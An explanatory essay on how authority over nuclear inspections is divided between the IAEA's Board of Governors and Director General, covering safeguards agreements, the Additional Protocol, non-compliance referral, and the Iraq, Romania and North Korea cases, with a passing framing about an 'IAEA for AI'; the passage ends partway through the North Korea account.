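# The IAEA's Board of Governors and Director General: who directs nuclear inspections, and whether the division suits a jointly built AI

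## How the Statute and safeguards agreements divide authority

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, is an intergovernmental organisation that promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its founding treaty, the IAEA Statute, opened for signature on 26 October 1956. The checks are called safeguards. States keep accounts of their uranium and plutonium, and inspectors verify those accounts by counting and weighing material and by using seals and cameras.

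Three organs share the work. All member states meet once a year in the General Conference, which approves the budget. The Board of Governors (the Board), made up of 35 member states, sets safeguards policy, supervises the staff and judges whether a state has kept its agreement. All the inspectors belong to the staff, or Secretariat, which works under a Director General. Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat, has held that post since 2019. The Director General can ask a state for access but cannot order it to do anything. This separation of political direction from technical work has attracted interest outside the nuclear field, most recently among people who want an "IAEA for AI".

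The IAEA's Statute and its safeguards agreements together determine who does what. The Statute creates the Agency's organs and binds every member. Safeguards agreements are contracts between the Agency and the state it inspects. Most follow the model in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists call INFCIRC/153. An agreement on this model is called a comprehensive safeguards agreement because it covers all of a state's nuclear material. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons obliges every party without nuclear weapons to conclude one.

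The model safeguards agreement mostly assigns tasks to "the Agency", without specifying whether that means an inspector, the Director General or the Board's 35 member governments. Article VI.F of the Statute gives the Board authority to carry out the Agency's functions, subject to its responsibilities to the General Conference. On a strict reading, then, "the Agency" means the Board unless some text gives the task to someone else. In practice, the Board leaves nearly all daily safeguards work to the Director General.

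### The Board and the General Conference

States join the Board by designation or election. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", then adds the most advanced member from each of eight world regions not represented among the ten. *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Board of Governors*, a reference page from the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), puts the number of designated seats at 13. The General Conference elects the other 22 members by regional quota. Latin America has five of these seats, Western Europe and Africa four each, Eastern Europe three, and the Asian and Pacific regions four between them. The last two seats are open to several regions. North America has no quota, so the United States and Canada sit by designation.

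Designated members serve for one year, but the Statute does not stop the Board from naming the same states every year. Elected members serve for two years and cannot stand again immediately in the same category. Eleven of the elected seats come up each September, and in 2025 they went to Belgium, Chile, Jordan, Lithuania, Niger, Peru, the Philippines, Portugal, Romania, Saudi Arabia and Togo (IAEA, 2025). These rules make states with large nuclear industries close to permanent members, while other states rotate. No member has a veto, unlike the permanent members of the UN Security Council.

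Member states have argued over the Board's composition since before the Agency existed. Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, a history that draws on the IAEA's archives, traces the Board's growth from 23 seats to 35. A further amendment, whose negotiation ended in 1999, has still not entered into force. Amendments are slow because they need a two-thirds vote in the General Conference and then acceptance by two thirds of all members. According to Mayhew, as of September 2026 twelve member states belong to no regional group and so cannot sit on the Board that would judge their compliance.

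The Board generally meets five times a year: in March and June, twice around the General Conference in September, and once towards the end of the year. It can also meet at short notice. NTI lists a session on 2 March 2022, six days after Russia invaded Ukraine, and another on 11 April 2024, after attacks on the Zaporizhzhya nuclear power plant.

Each member has one vote, and two thirds of the members (24 of 35) make a quorum. The Board decides most questions by a simple majority of those present and voting. The amount of the budget requires two thirds, as does any other class of question the Board chooses to add. A simple majority is therefore enough to find that a state has broken its safeguards agreement. Because abstentions do not count as votes, such a finding can pass with well under half of the Board in favour. The Board also decides many things without a vote, sometimes by endorsing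 its chair's summary of the discussion.

The General Conference opened its seventieth yearly session on 14 September 2026, according to Global Issues' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026). Every member has a vote in the Conference, which can discuss anything within the scope of the Statute but on most matters can only recommend. The Director General drafts the budget and the Board submits it to the Conference, which can approve it by a two-thirds vote or return it with recommendations, but cannot change the figures itself.

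Under Article V, the Conference approves the reports the Agency sends to the United Nations, except reports of non-compliance. The Board alone is responsible for those, so member states outside the Board have no formal part in them.

### The Director General and the staff

The Board appoints the Director General for four years, subject to the General Conference's approval. According to NTI's chronology, Yukiya Amano died in office in July 2019, and the Board named Cornel Feruta acting head within days. The Board appointed Grossi on 30 October, and he took office in December after the Conference approved his appointment. The Board reappointed him in March 2023.

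Article VII of the Statute puts the Director General "under the authority of and subject to the control of the Board of Governors". He works under regulations the Board adopts, and he hires, pays and dismisses staff on terms the Board sets. The same article forbids him and his staff to "seek or receive instructions from any source external to the Agency". Every member state promises not to try to influence them in their duties.

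These two rules are consistent because a Board resolution comes from inside the Agency, while an instruction from a single member government comes from outside it. The 35 governments on the Board can direct the Director General together, in a meeting and on the record, but none of them may do so separately. For example, a member's foreign ministry may not telephone the Director General with instructions, even if its ambassador voted for a Board resolution containing them an hour earlier.

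Article VII leaves open how far the Board's collective instructions may reach, including whether a majority could tell the inspectors what to conclude. A government that wants a strong Board can point out that "subject to the control" carries no exception for technical findings. The Secretariat's best answer is that the promise not to influence staff binds each member even when it votes, and that Article XII gives the inspectors their own responsibility to determine whether a state complies. I find the Secretariat's reading more natural, at least for findings of fact, because an inspectorate would be of little use if the Board could overrule its measurements by vote. But this reading is an inference, and no clause in the Statute plainly protects a finding from the Board.

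### What happens after inspectors find a breach

Article XII.C sets out how a report of non-compliance gets from an inspector to the Security Council. Inspectors who find non-compliance must tell the Director General. He "shall thereupon transmit the report" to the Board. This wording appears to give him no discretion to withhold it. If the Board finds that non-compliance has occurred, it calls on the state to remedy it at once and reports it to all member states, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

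If the state still does not correct the violation within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off assistance and call for the return of material and equipment. As a further step, the General Conference can suspend the state's membership rights by a two-thirds vote on the Board's recommendation. These measures put little pressure on a state that receives nothing from the Agency. Only the Security Council can impose binding sanctions, which is why the report to it matters so much.

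Article XII was written in 1956 on the expectation that the Agency would hold stocks of nuclear material and supply them to projects. It therefore addresses a "recipient State", and its remedies consist largely of taking back what was supplied. The article also applies, "to the extent relevant", to other arrangements under which states ask for safeguards. Comprehensive safeguards agreements rest on that provision, although the article has never suited them perfectly.

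### The model agreement: who may ask, who may insist

INFCIRC/153 is easier to follow through an example of an escalating disagreement. It might begin when a state has sent its reports and inspectors have made their usual visits, but the Secretariat still cannot tell whether the declarations are right.

Under paragraph 73, "the Agency" may make a special inspection if it considers its information inadequate for its task. An inspection is special if it goes beyond the routine effort or involves access to information or places outside the ordinary access rules. The paragraph does not mention the Board. In practice, the Director General judges whether the information is inadequate and requests the inspection. Such requests have been rare.

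Paragraph 77 then obliges the state and the Agency to consult at once. The inspectors may obtain the additional access "in agreement with the State", so at this stage the state can keep them out by refusing. If they disagree, paragraph 21 lets the state have the Board consider any question about the agreement, and the Board must invite it to take part in the discussion. Under paragraph 22, either party can take an unsettled dispute to three arbitrators. Each side names one, and those two choose the chair. If a place stays empty for 30 days, the President of the International Court of Justice can fill it. The tribunal's decision binds both sides.

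A state with something to hide could delay verification by using every step of that procedure. Paragraph 18 guards against this. After hearing from the Director General, the Board may judge that some step by the state is "essential and urgent" for verification. It can then demand that the state take this step at once, whether or not arbitration has begun. The Board needs the Director General's report before it can do this, and his request becomes a formal demand only when the Board adopts it.

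Paragraph 19 goes further by allowing the Board to find, after examining what the Director General has reported, that the Agency "is not able to verify" that no diversion has taken place. The Board does not have to find that the state diverted anything. After such a finding, it may make the reports in Article XII.C, including the one to the Security Council. It must first weigh how much assurance the existing measures give and allow the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

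Paragraph 22 excludes these findings from arbitration. Inspected states can fairly complain that an ordinary dispute over access goes to a neutral tribunal, while the most serious finding is left to a committee of governments, some of them possibly hostile. The counterargument is that a state able to litigate the finding could delay the Security Council's attention until the case ended, even though the matter is urgent.

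States also have a say over who inspects them. The Statute requires the Agency only to consult a state before designating inspectors, but paragraph 9 of the model requires the state's consent. The Director General sends the state each proposed inspector's name, nationality and qualifications. The state has 30 days to reply, and he designates those it accepts. The state can also object later, and the model does not require it to give reasons. The Agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General refers the matter to the Board "with a view to appropriate action", a phrase the model does not explain.

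### Complementary access under the Additional Protocol

Comprehensive agreements give inspectors good access to places the state has declared, but make it difficult to reach anywhere else. In 1997 the Board approved a second model, the Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), to make access beyond declared places routine. A state accepts it as a separate agreement. The text appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

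The state first declares much more than before, including uranium mines, nuclear research that involves no nuclear material, the buildings on each nuclear site and its plans for the next ten years. The Agency may then ask for what the protocol calls complementary access. It can go to any place on a nuclear site to check for anything undeclared, or to other declared locations to resolve a question or inconsistency. It can also name a location that the state never declared and take environmental samples there, which may reveal traces of past nuclear work. It must give at least 24 hours' notice, or two hours (less in exceptional circumstances) for a place on a site where inspectors are already working.

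When the Secretariat decides that it has a question, it can make the visit without a Board vote. It first puts its reasons in writing and normally gives the state a chance to explain. This process is intended to be quicker and less dramatic than a special inspection, and it is.

The Board approves the general terms in advance. It approves each state's protocol and each official who may serve as an inspector. It must also approve wide-area environmental sampling, which takes samples from across a whole region, before the Agency can request it anywhere. The protocol also reverses the rule on naming inspectors. Once the Director General has notified a state of the Board's approval, the state is taken to accept the official unless it objects within three months.

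States kept some protections. The Agency may not seek to verify the new declarations "mechanistically or systematically". A state can ask for managed access, which lets it shield commercial secrets or weapons-relevant information while inspectors still do enough to answer their question. If it cannot provide access to an undeclared location, it may try to satisfy the Agency at a neighbouring one or by other means. So the protocol gives the Secretariat more initiative than paragraph 73 does, but a special inspection backed by the Board is still the stronger instrument in a confrontation.

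### One inspection, from plan to yearly conclusion

A plant that makes reactor fuel might handle 100 tonnes of uranium a year, enriched to 4 per cent. The state keeps the accounts of this uranium and reports inventory changes to the Agency within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur. It reports again after each physical stocktaking.

The Secretariat plans the visits, within a ceiling that the model agreement fixes by formula. The formula uses "effective kilograms", a measure that gives more weight to more highly enriched uranium. For this plant one multiplies the weight by the square of the enrichment: 100,000 kg × 0.04² = 160 effective kilograms. The yearly maximum for a plant of this type is a third of an inspector-year, which the model counts as 100 days, plus 0.4 days for each effective kilogram:

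100 + (0.4 × 160) = 164 inspector-days.

A reactor can receive at most 50 person-days of routine inspection a year. Within that limit, the Secretariat decides the number and timing of visits using criteria such as the form of the material and the quality of the state's accounting, and it must keep visits to the minimum needed for effective safeguards. A later reform changed how it plans them. The Board is involved only if the Agency and the state want to amend the maximum figures, since it must determine that the amendment is reasonable.

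The plant then receives a week's notice, with the inspectors' names. Plants that hold plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent get 24 hours, and the Agency may make some routine visits without warning. State officials may accompany the inspectors, who go to agreed points in the plant, check records against reports, make their own measurements, and apply seals where the arrangements with the state provide for them. The inspectors may not run equipment or give orders to the plant's staff, so they must ask if they need a machine started.

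Suppose the books show 25,000 kg in the plant at stocktaking and the inspectors can confirm 24,990 kg. The missing 10 kg is "material unaccounted for". The Agency gives this amount in its technical conclusion, along with the limits of accuracy of the measurements. In a plant that handles powder and scrap by the tonne, a difference this small may just be measurement error. The Agency tells the state its results and conclusions.

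The Board has seen nothing of this visit so far. Each year the Secretariat reports its findings to the Board in the Safeguards Implementation Report, which gives a conclusion for every state under safeguards. If a state has no Additional Protocol, the conclusion covers only declared material. If a protocol is in force, the Secretariat can also conclude, once it has done enough work, that it found no sign of undeclared material. It also sends the conclusions from that work to the state each year.

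The Board would struggle to look much more closely at inspections. Grossi told the Security Council that the past year's work took more than 14,000 inspector-days and covered more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, according to Shorouk News' *الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية*. Because the Board meets five times a year, it depends on what the Director General chooses to raise in written reports and in his opening statement at each session. In a June 2026 statement (IAEA, 2026), he told the Board how the conflict around Iran was damaging safeguards and reminded it of his briefing on a drone strike at the Barakah nuclear plant in the United Arab Emirates.

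Confidentiality rules further limit what the Board sees. Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 bars the Agency from passing safeguards information to any state, organisation or person. The Agency may give the Board specific information about a state, but "only to the extent necessary" for the Agency to meet its responsibilities. Even a summary of the material under safeguards may be published only if the Board decides to publish it and the states concerned consent. The Board would therefore normally learn that the Secretariat was satisfied with the fuel plant's country, but would have no right to the plant's process data or information about its customers.

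Inspected states have good reason to want paragraph 5's limit on what the Board sees. The Board consists of governments, so a document sent to it reaches 35 foreign ministries, probably including those of commercial competitors and enemies. Without the limit, many states would let inspectors see less. But it also means that the Board has to judge compliance on evidence selected by others. Paragraph 5 does not name the person who decides what is "necessary". The Director General's staff hold the files, so he decides in the first instance. A Board that distrusted his selection could instruct him to report more, and he could answer that the agreement with the state forbids it. The model agreement has no separate procedure for resolving that dispute.

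### Must the Board refer a breach to the Security Council?

Lawyers and diplomats disagree about who decides that a breach counts as "non-compliance", and whether the Board must then report it.

Article XII.C is ambiguous about who decides whether a state is in non-compliance. The inspectors are to report "any non-compliance", which suggests that they apply the label. The Board then acts on the non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", which suggests that the label has no legal effect until the Board adopts it. I think the better reading reconciles the two by treating the inspectors' report as an allegation and the Board's finding as the verdict. The Director General's choice of words is still delicate, because writing "non-compliance" starts the formal procedure. He can instead report the same facts as "failures" or "inconsistencies", which leaves the Board free to decide what to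 call them.

Neither the Statute nor the model safeguards agreement defines non-compliance. The Statute defines only kinds of nuclear material, and the model agreement's long list of definitions covers accounting terms. A report that arrives a month late and a secret enrichment plant are both breaches. Almost everyone would refer the secret plant to the Security Council and hardly anyone would refer the late report, but neither text contains a rule for distinguishing them.

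The case for a duty to report non-compliance rests on the verbs of Article XII.C. The Board "shall report the non-compliance", but under the next sentence it "may" suspend assistance, so the drafters evidently knew how to grant discretion when they wanted to. Under Article III.B.4, the Agency likewise "shall notify the Security Council" of questions within the Council's competence. Another argument for a duty is fairness, since automatic referral would treat a powerful Board member's ally and its rival the same way.

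Those who think the Board has a choice rely on the agreements. Paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153 provides that the Board "may make the reports". INFCIRC/66, an older model for agreements that cover only particular facilities or materials, provides more bluntly that in the event of "any non-compliance", the Agency "may take the measures" in Article XII.C. States accepted safeguards on these terms, which are more specific than the Statute and were written long after it. Another argument, a practical one, is that a state that admits and repairs an old violation might reasonably expect better treatment than one that goes on lying, and a Board with no discretion would discourage such admissions.

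Paragraph 19 covers the case in which the Agency cannot verify that there was no diversion. A choice about reporting that uncertainty need not imply a choice about reporting an established breach, which weakens the argument from this paragraph. INFCIRC/66 is stronger evidence for such a choice because it deals with non-compliance itself. But an agreement with a state records what that state has consented to, and "may" is the ordinary way to write that the other party is entitled to do something. That wording need not release the Board from a duty owed to the Agency's other members. Article III.D of the Statute also requires safeguards agreements to be in accordance with the Statute, so the Statute should prevail if the two do conflict.

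The texts better support the view that the Board must report non-compliance once it has formally found it. This duty binds the Board only weakly, because Article XII.C sets no deadline for either the finding or the report. A majority that wants to keep a case from the Security Council can express concern, ask for further reports and avoid the word "non-compliance" indefinitely, and the Board's practice on referral has been uneven.

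The Statute provides a way to get an authoritative answer. Disputes about its interpretation go to the International Court of Justice if negotiation fails, and the Board or the General Conference may ask the Court for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorises it. A Board majority that wants to keep its freedom to act has little reason to request an opinion.

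## Iraq, 1991–2003: the Security Council instructs the Director General directly

Ordinarily, a case passes from the inspectors to the Director General, then to the Board, and finally to the Security Council. In 1991, at the end of a war it had authorised against Iraq, the Council instead gave the Director General a list of tasks, and he told the Board what he was doing about them.

### A weapons programme beside the safeguarded reactors

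Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and later accepted a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Before the 1991 war, IAEA inspectors went twice a year to its Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre, near Baghdad, where they saw two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. According to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), these areas covered little more than a quarter of the site. Iraq did much of its secret work in the other buildings, which routine inspections did not reach.

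Dillon and Baute, who led the IAEA's Iraq team in succession, estimate in *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq* that the programme cost more than three billion dollars. Its main method was electromagnetic separation, in which magnets bend a beam of uranium ions and the lighter isotope, the one useful in weapons, curves more tightly. The United States had used this method in the Manhattan Project and then dropped it, and in the spring of 1991 the IAEA team began by looking for centrifuges instead. Two separation plants, one of them almost built, would together have made about 20 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one bomb. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash project to extract weapons-usable uranium from its safeguarded research reactor fuel. Inspectors later found that fuel apparently intact.

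Dillon and Baute accept that safeguards failed in Iraq, but blame the design of the system and not the Secretariat's work within it. They argue that the inspectors checked declarations because member states had asked them to do that. This explanation fits the enrichment plants well, but it fits the plutonium less well. Iraq irradiated undeclared uranium in a reactor that the inspectors did visit, and separated about three grams of plutonium from it. In a Board debate recorded in the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991), Iraq's representative argued that the Agency knew what the reactor could do and should have asked the staff to log the irradiation. The German member replied that a state wishing to comply would have logged it without being asked. He was right about Iraq's duty, but that does not explain why the inspectors missed the irradiation.

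There were also clues outside Iraq's declarations. Dillon and Baute concede that press reports from the late 1980s should have aroused suspicion, and they presume that national intelligence agencies knew more. Nobody had given the Secretariat the job of putting such information together.

### What resolution 687 added

On 3 April 1991, the UN Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in *Resolution 687*, acting under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind states. In paragraph 13, it requested "the Director-General of the International Atomic Energy Agency" to inspect Iraq's nuclear capabilities immediately. He had 45 days to produce a plan for destroying, removing or rendering harmless everything usable for nuclear weapons, and another 45 days to carry it out once the Council approved. He also had to design a system of long-term monitoring. The request went through the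 UN Secretary-General, and the resolution does not mention the Board of Governors.

Hans Blix, then Director General, set up an Action Team of three senior professionals and two clerical staff on 15 April. Maurizio Zifferero, one of his deputies, led the team, which reported directly to Blix. Blix borrowed inspectors from the safeguards department and weapons experts from governments. The Board met at his request on 6 May, after the team had started work and eight days before the first inspectors flew to Baghdad. The IAEA's chronology (1991) records that the Board "noted with appreciation" what he had done and asked him to keep it informed.

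At that meeting, Blix told the Board that Chapter VII of the UN Charter, combined with the agreement governing relations between the UN and the IAEA, required the Agency itself to cooperate with the Security Council. He needed this argument because the Council is outside the Agency, so its request seemed to fall under the ban on outside instructions in Article VII of the IAEA Statute. On his view, he was carrying out an obligation of the whole organisation, and the Board remained his superior. But the Board had very little left to decide, since it could hardly order him to disobey the Council.

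Resolution 687 took away protections that Iraq had under its safeguards agreement, such as being able to reject inspectors or dispute their access. Iraq had to accept urgent inspection of any site that it declared or the UN designated, and hand over its weapons-usable material. The Council would not lift its ban on Iraqi oil and other exports until it agreed that Iraq had met all the disarmament terms. In October 1991 the Council approved Blix's monitoring plan, whose access rights Dillon and Baute call "far beyond anything that a state would voluntarily concede".

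Iraq at first said it had nothing to declare. In late June its soldiers stopped inspectors at the gate of a military camp. Meanwhile, two of the team climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit, and two others drove after it. They photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with enrichment equipment, according to Thorne. The Council sent Blix and two senior UN officials to Baghdad to insist on access, and on 7 July Iraq admitted to a large enrichment programme, but not to wanting a bomb. In September, in two buildings in central Baghdad, inspectors found the documents that proved the weapons work. Iraqi authorities then held the inspectors in the car park for four days because the inspectors would not give the papers back.

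When Iraq refused to let inspectors through the camp gate in 1991, the Security Council sent a delegation within days. Under an ordinary safeguards agreement, the refusal would only have begun a consultation.

### Sharing the work with the Special Commission

The Council created a separate body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), to deal with Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles. It also told UNSCOM to give the Director General "assistance and cooperation", a phrase that Baute (2004), in *Timeline Iraq*, describes as vague at best. Although the IAEA ran the nuclear inspections, UNSCOM clearly had the formal right to designate sites for inspection that Iraq had not declared, including nuclear ones.

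The IAEA already had inspectors who had worked together, while UNSCOM had to build its missile and chemical teams from nothing. But the IAEA depended on UNSCOM for transport and other support. When UNSCOM withdrew from Iraq on 16 December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, the nuclear inspectors left too, according to an IAEA report reproduced by the Acronym Institute. The IAEA had no dispute with Iraq as serious as UNSCOM's at the time. In October 1997 it had told the Council that it saw no sign that Iraq still had any practical ability to make nuclear weapons.

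The Council had also assigned the work without a secure source of funds, and Dillon and Baute complain that shortages often held up both organisations. The 45 days the Council allowed for the destruction and removal work were too few, and the IAEA practically completed that work only in early 1994.

### The Board's finding of July 1991

The Board, not the Council, still judged whether Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement. Blix reported that it had. On 18 July 1991 the Board found, "on the basis of the report of the Director General", that Iraq had not complied, and reported this to the Security Council and the General Assembly under Article XII.C. The Security Council's five permanent members had jointly submitted the IAEA draft resolution on Iraq's non-compliance (1991), which contained the same finding. The Australian member called the case the first of its kind under the Non-Proliferation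 Treaty.

The referral had a legal use, although it looks circular because inspectors working for the Council had found the evidence for the verdict that the Board sent back to it. The Soviet member told the Board in September that its July resolution had supplied the basis for the Council's own finding, in resolution 707 of August, that Iraq had breached the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Resolution 707 also kept the Council's judgement separate from the IAEA's. It banned almost all nuclear activity in Iraq until the Council was satisfied about the disarmament terms and the IAEA about the safeguards agreement.

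Iraq was a member of the Board and so took part in judging its own case, while Kuwait could speak only as an observer. At the September meeting, where the Board took up the plutonium, the Iraqi representative said that his government had opened every site and supplied all the information requested. He asked why nobody had questioned the American bombing of Iraq's nuclear facilities in February, and accused other members of protecting South Africa from special inspections. The complaint about double standards had some merit, but it did not answer the charge of undeclared plutonium. In his summary, the chairman said that the Board took note of "further non-compliance", recorded Iraq's objections and declared the matter decided without a vote.

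Canada's representative told the meeting that the Council had been able to agree essentially because Iraq was the aggressor in the Gulf war and had lost it. He said such a situation "might not prevail" the next time a state broke its agreement.

### Intelligence services and the inspections

The inspectors found as much as they did partly because governments told them where to look. Overhead imagery from member states led to the sighting of the convoy. Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first chairman, told the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war, that American data had identified the Baghdad building where the documents were held. The IAEA also used photographs from American U-2 aircraft, and some of its experts came from national weapons laboratories.

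Iraq complained for years that inspectors also passed intelligence to governments. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on Iraqi security communications for its own purposes. Scott Ritter, an American who had resigned from UNSCOM the previous summer, made similar accusations. Richard Butler, then UNSCOM's chairman, denied that it had spied for any government, and American officials said that their help had supported the search for hidden weapons.

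The accusation was mainly about UNSCOM, but it also affected the IAEA, which shared UNSCOM's logistics and sometimes its staff. Dillon and Baute reply that information is of little value unless whoever holds it passes it to the inspectors. They are right that an inspectorate without such help would have missed the convoy. But they do not address what a borrowed expert tells his own government when he gets home, which no IAEA rule could fully control. The Council tried to reduce this problem in December 1999 by replacing UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), whose inspectors were UN employees and not on loan from governments.

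A separate danger was that governments would feed the inspectors bad information. The IAEA had to deal with exactly that in 2003.

### Resolution 1441 and the reports of 2003

No inspector worked in Iraq under the Council's mandate for almost four years. In October 2002 the American government published a CIA paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, which stated without qualification that Iraq had continued those programmes. On 8 November the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1441, which found Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations, offered it a "final opportunity" to comply and warned of "serious consequences". The resolution gave inspectors unrestricted access to any site, including presidential palaces, and the right to interview anyone they chose in private. The Council again addressed the Director General directly, instructing him and Blix, who now headed UNMOVIC,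 to report any Iraqi obstruction to it at once.

The Director General was now Mohamed ElBaradei, an Egyptian lawyer. On 27 January 2003, after 60 days of inspections, he told the Council that the IAEA had so far found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. On 14 February he said that the work had moved from what the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* (2003) calls the "reconnaissance phase" to the "investigative phase". On 7 March he reported no evidence or plausible indication of a revival, but he still wanted more time to complete the investigation.

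That day he also dismissed two of the main pieces of evidence against Iraq. One was a set of documents that appeared to record a sale of uranium by Niger, which had sold uranium to Iraq before. The IAEA compared the documents with correspondence from Niger's government, as VOA's *ElBaradei Dismisses Allegations Iraq Tried to Import Uranium from Niger* (2003) reported, and consulted outside experts. ElBaradei told the Council that the documents were "not authentic" and the allegations based on them "unfounded". He also rejected the American claim that Iraq had sought high-strength aluminium tubes for centrifuges. Warrick's *Some Evidence on Iraq Called Fake* (2003) noted that President George W. Bush had made this claim in two major speeches.

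Four days later, an internal CIA paper, *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), stated that the agency did "not dispute" ElBaradei's conclusion about the Niger documents. It added that the United States had expressed concern about the documents when it handed them over in February. The US government approved the copy cited here for release in 2019.

The United States, Britain and their allies invaded on 20 March. They had arguments for not waiting. The IAEA had missed an entire weapons programme before 1991, and ElBaradei described his work as unfinished. The nuclear file was only one of several, and Blix still had open questions about chemical and biological weapons. Britain and the United States also argued that Iraq's breaches had revived the Council's earlier authority to use force, though most Council members did not accept that Resolution 1441 permitted an invasion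 without a further decision. None of these arguments strengthened the nuclear evidence. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and, as Baute wrote in 2004, found nothing to contradict the IAEA. David Kay, the group's first leader and the chief inspector at the stand-offs of 1991, said "we were all wrong" about the pre-war estimates.

Baute attributes the IAEA's accuracy partly to its having 137 member states, which forced it to keep its distance from any single government's agenda. He was describing his own office, but the record of 2003 supports him. ElBaradei publicly contradicted the United States, the Agency's most powerful member, days before the war. The Council's division probably helped. France, Russia and China wanted the inspections to continue, so the Council as a body could not have instructed him to reach a different finding. No case has yet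 tested whether a Director General could hold out against a Council united behind a false claim.

The Council had never promised to act on what the inspectors found. In the 1990s, as Dillon and Baute explain, it asked the Director General to report facts and kept the judgement of compliance for itself, so his reports avoided "value judgements". This protected the findings from the Council's politics but also left its members free to disregard them. Resolution 1441 required the Council only to meet and "consider" a report of obstruction, and a government that had decided on war did not need a finding from ElBaradei to proceed.

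The mandate survived the invasion, but the occupying powers controlled entry to Iraq. In June 2003, after looting at Tuwaitha, the Pentagon let an IAEA team in for a single check under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pentagon officials stressed to the Associated Press that the check was not a weapons inspection and set no precedent for one. The team recovered and resealed almost all the nuclear material. A year later, the IAEA's Iraq office was still in Vienna, waiting for the Security Council to send it back.

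## Special inspections: Romania, North Korea and Syria

Inspectors in Iraq had rights that only a defeated country would accept. In other countries, the IAEA had to search for hidden material with the powers in its ordinary safeguards agreements. The strongest of these was the special inspection under paragraphs 73 and 77 of the model agreement. By the end of 1991, the Agency had never used it at an undeclared site.

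### The Board's decision of February 1992

In November 1991 the Secretariat sent the Board a paper on special inspections. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history funded by the US Department of Energy, follows the debate through the Board's records. The Secretariat argued that existing agreements already allowed special inspections in undeclared as well as declared places. It asked the Board only to take note that Blix intended to use them, not to grant new powers. The evidence for an inspection could come from scientific journals, export data or what governments had collected by "national means", meaning intelligence. Blix planned a small unit under his own direction to assess this evidence.

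Britain supported him. In a written answer in December 1991, Prime Minister John Major endorsed special inspections and pointed out that the Agency needed information about undeclared activities before it could use them (Hansard, 1991). Without that information, inspectors cannot name a place to visit.

On 25 February 1992, after long consultations among the regional groups, the Board reaffirmed the Agency's right to make special inspections "when necessary and appropriate" and to obtain access to additional information and locations. It expected such inspections to happen "only on rare occasions", a phrase Blix reported to the General Conference in the IAEA's *Strengthening of the Safeguards System* (1992). The decision did not explicitly mention undeclared sites, but its aim of bringing all of a state's nuclear material under safeguards would make little sense if inspectors could go only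 where the state had already invited them. According to the IAEA's record of the meeting, one delegate told the General Conference that the Board had confirmed the power "wherever there were indications of undeclared nuclear materials or activities".

Rosenthal and colleagues point out that "rare occasions" can mean two things. The Board may have expected few violations, and so few reasons to inspect. Or it may have wanted the Secretariat to try everything else first, even when it suspected a violation.

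The decision also did not mention foreign intelligence. Germany and Belgium complained about this as soon as the Board adopted the text. The German representative said that the Director General alone should decide whether and when to arrange a special inspection, and that he had a responsibility to critically assess and use all the information he had, whatever its source. France thought the text already allowed the use of such information, while other members spoke only of "additional information". So the Board supported Blix in requesting special inspections, but its members had not agreed on whether he could base a request on a photograph from an American satellite.

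### Romania asks for an inspection

The first request came from the inspected state. On 29 April 1992 Romania's government told the Agency that scientists under Nicolae Ceaușescu, the dictator overthrown in 1989, had secretly done laboratory research on reprocessing, the chemical extraction of plutonium from used reactor fuel. It asked for a special inspection. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1992) reproduces the letter in which Blix described the result. Inspectors confirmed that the experiments had taken place in December 1985 and yielded about 100 milligrams of plutonium. The Agency normally assumes that a first bomb needs eight kilograms, 80,000 times as much.

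Blix reported non-compliance to the Board on 17 June, 49 days after the request. The Board said it was satisfied that Romania had corrected the problem, and thanked the government for coming forward. It still reported the case to the Security Council and the General Assembly "for information purposes", because it understood Article XII.C to require this.

The Romanian case is useful evidence in the dispute over whether the Board must refer a breach. In 1992 the Board thought it had to report even a tiny, old and confessed violation, and it softened the referral by wording it gently. The referral also came with thanks, which weakens the argument that automatic referral would discourage governments from confessing. But Romania's new rulers were exposing their predecessors, and a government reporting its own violation might be less comfortable with being referred.

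### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement came into force only on 10 April 1992. In its first declaration, on 4 May, the country listed a nearly finished reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, which it called the Radiochemical Laboratory. It told the IAEA it had used the plant once, in 1990, to treat some damaged fuel rods, and had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium.

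Inspectors could test that account because irradiated fuel contains several isotopes of plutonium, in proportions that depend on how long the fuel stayed in the reactor. If North Korea had processed a single batch, the plutonium and the waste left over from it should have matched. The inspectors sampled both and took swipes from the sealed boxes in which staff had handled the plutonium.

The plutonium and waste samples did not match. In a briefing to the Security Council published by the IAEA (1993), Blix compared them to two gloves from different pairs, each missing its match. The mismatch suggested that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste it had not shown. The analysis also suggested several rounds of reprocessing, but it could not establish how much plutonium was missing. Blix said the amount might be grams or kilograms.

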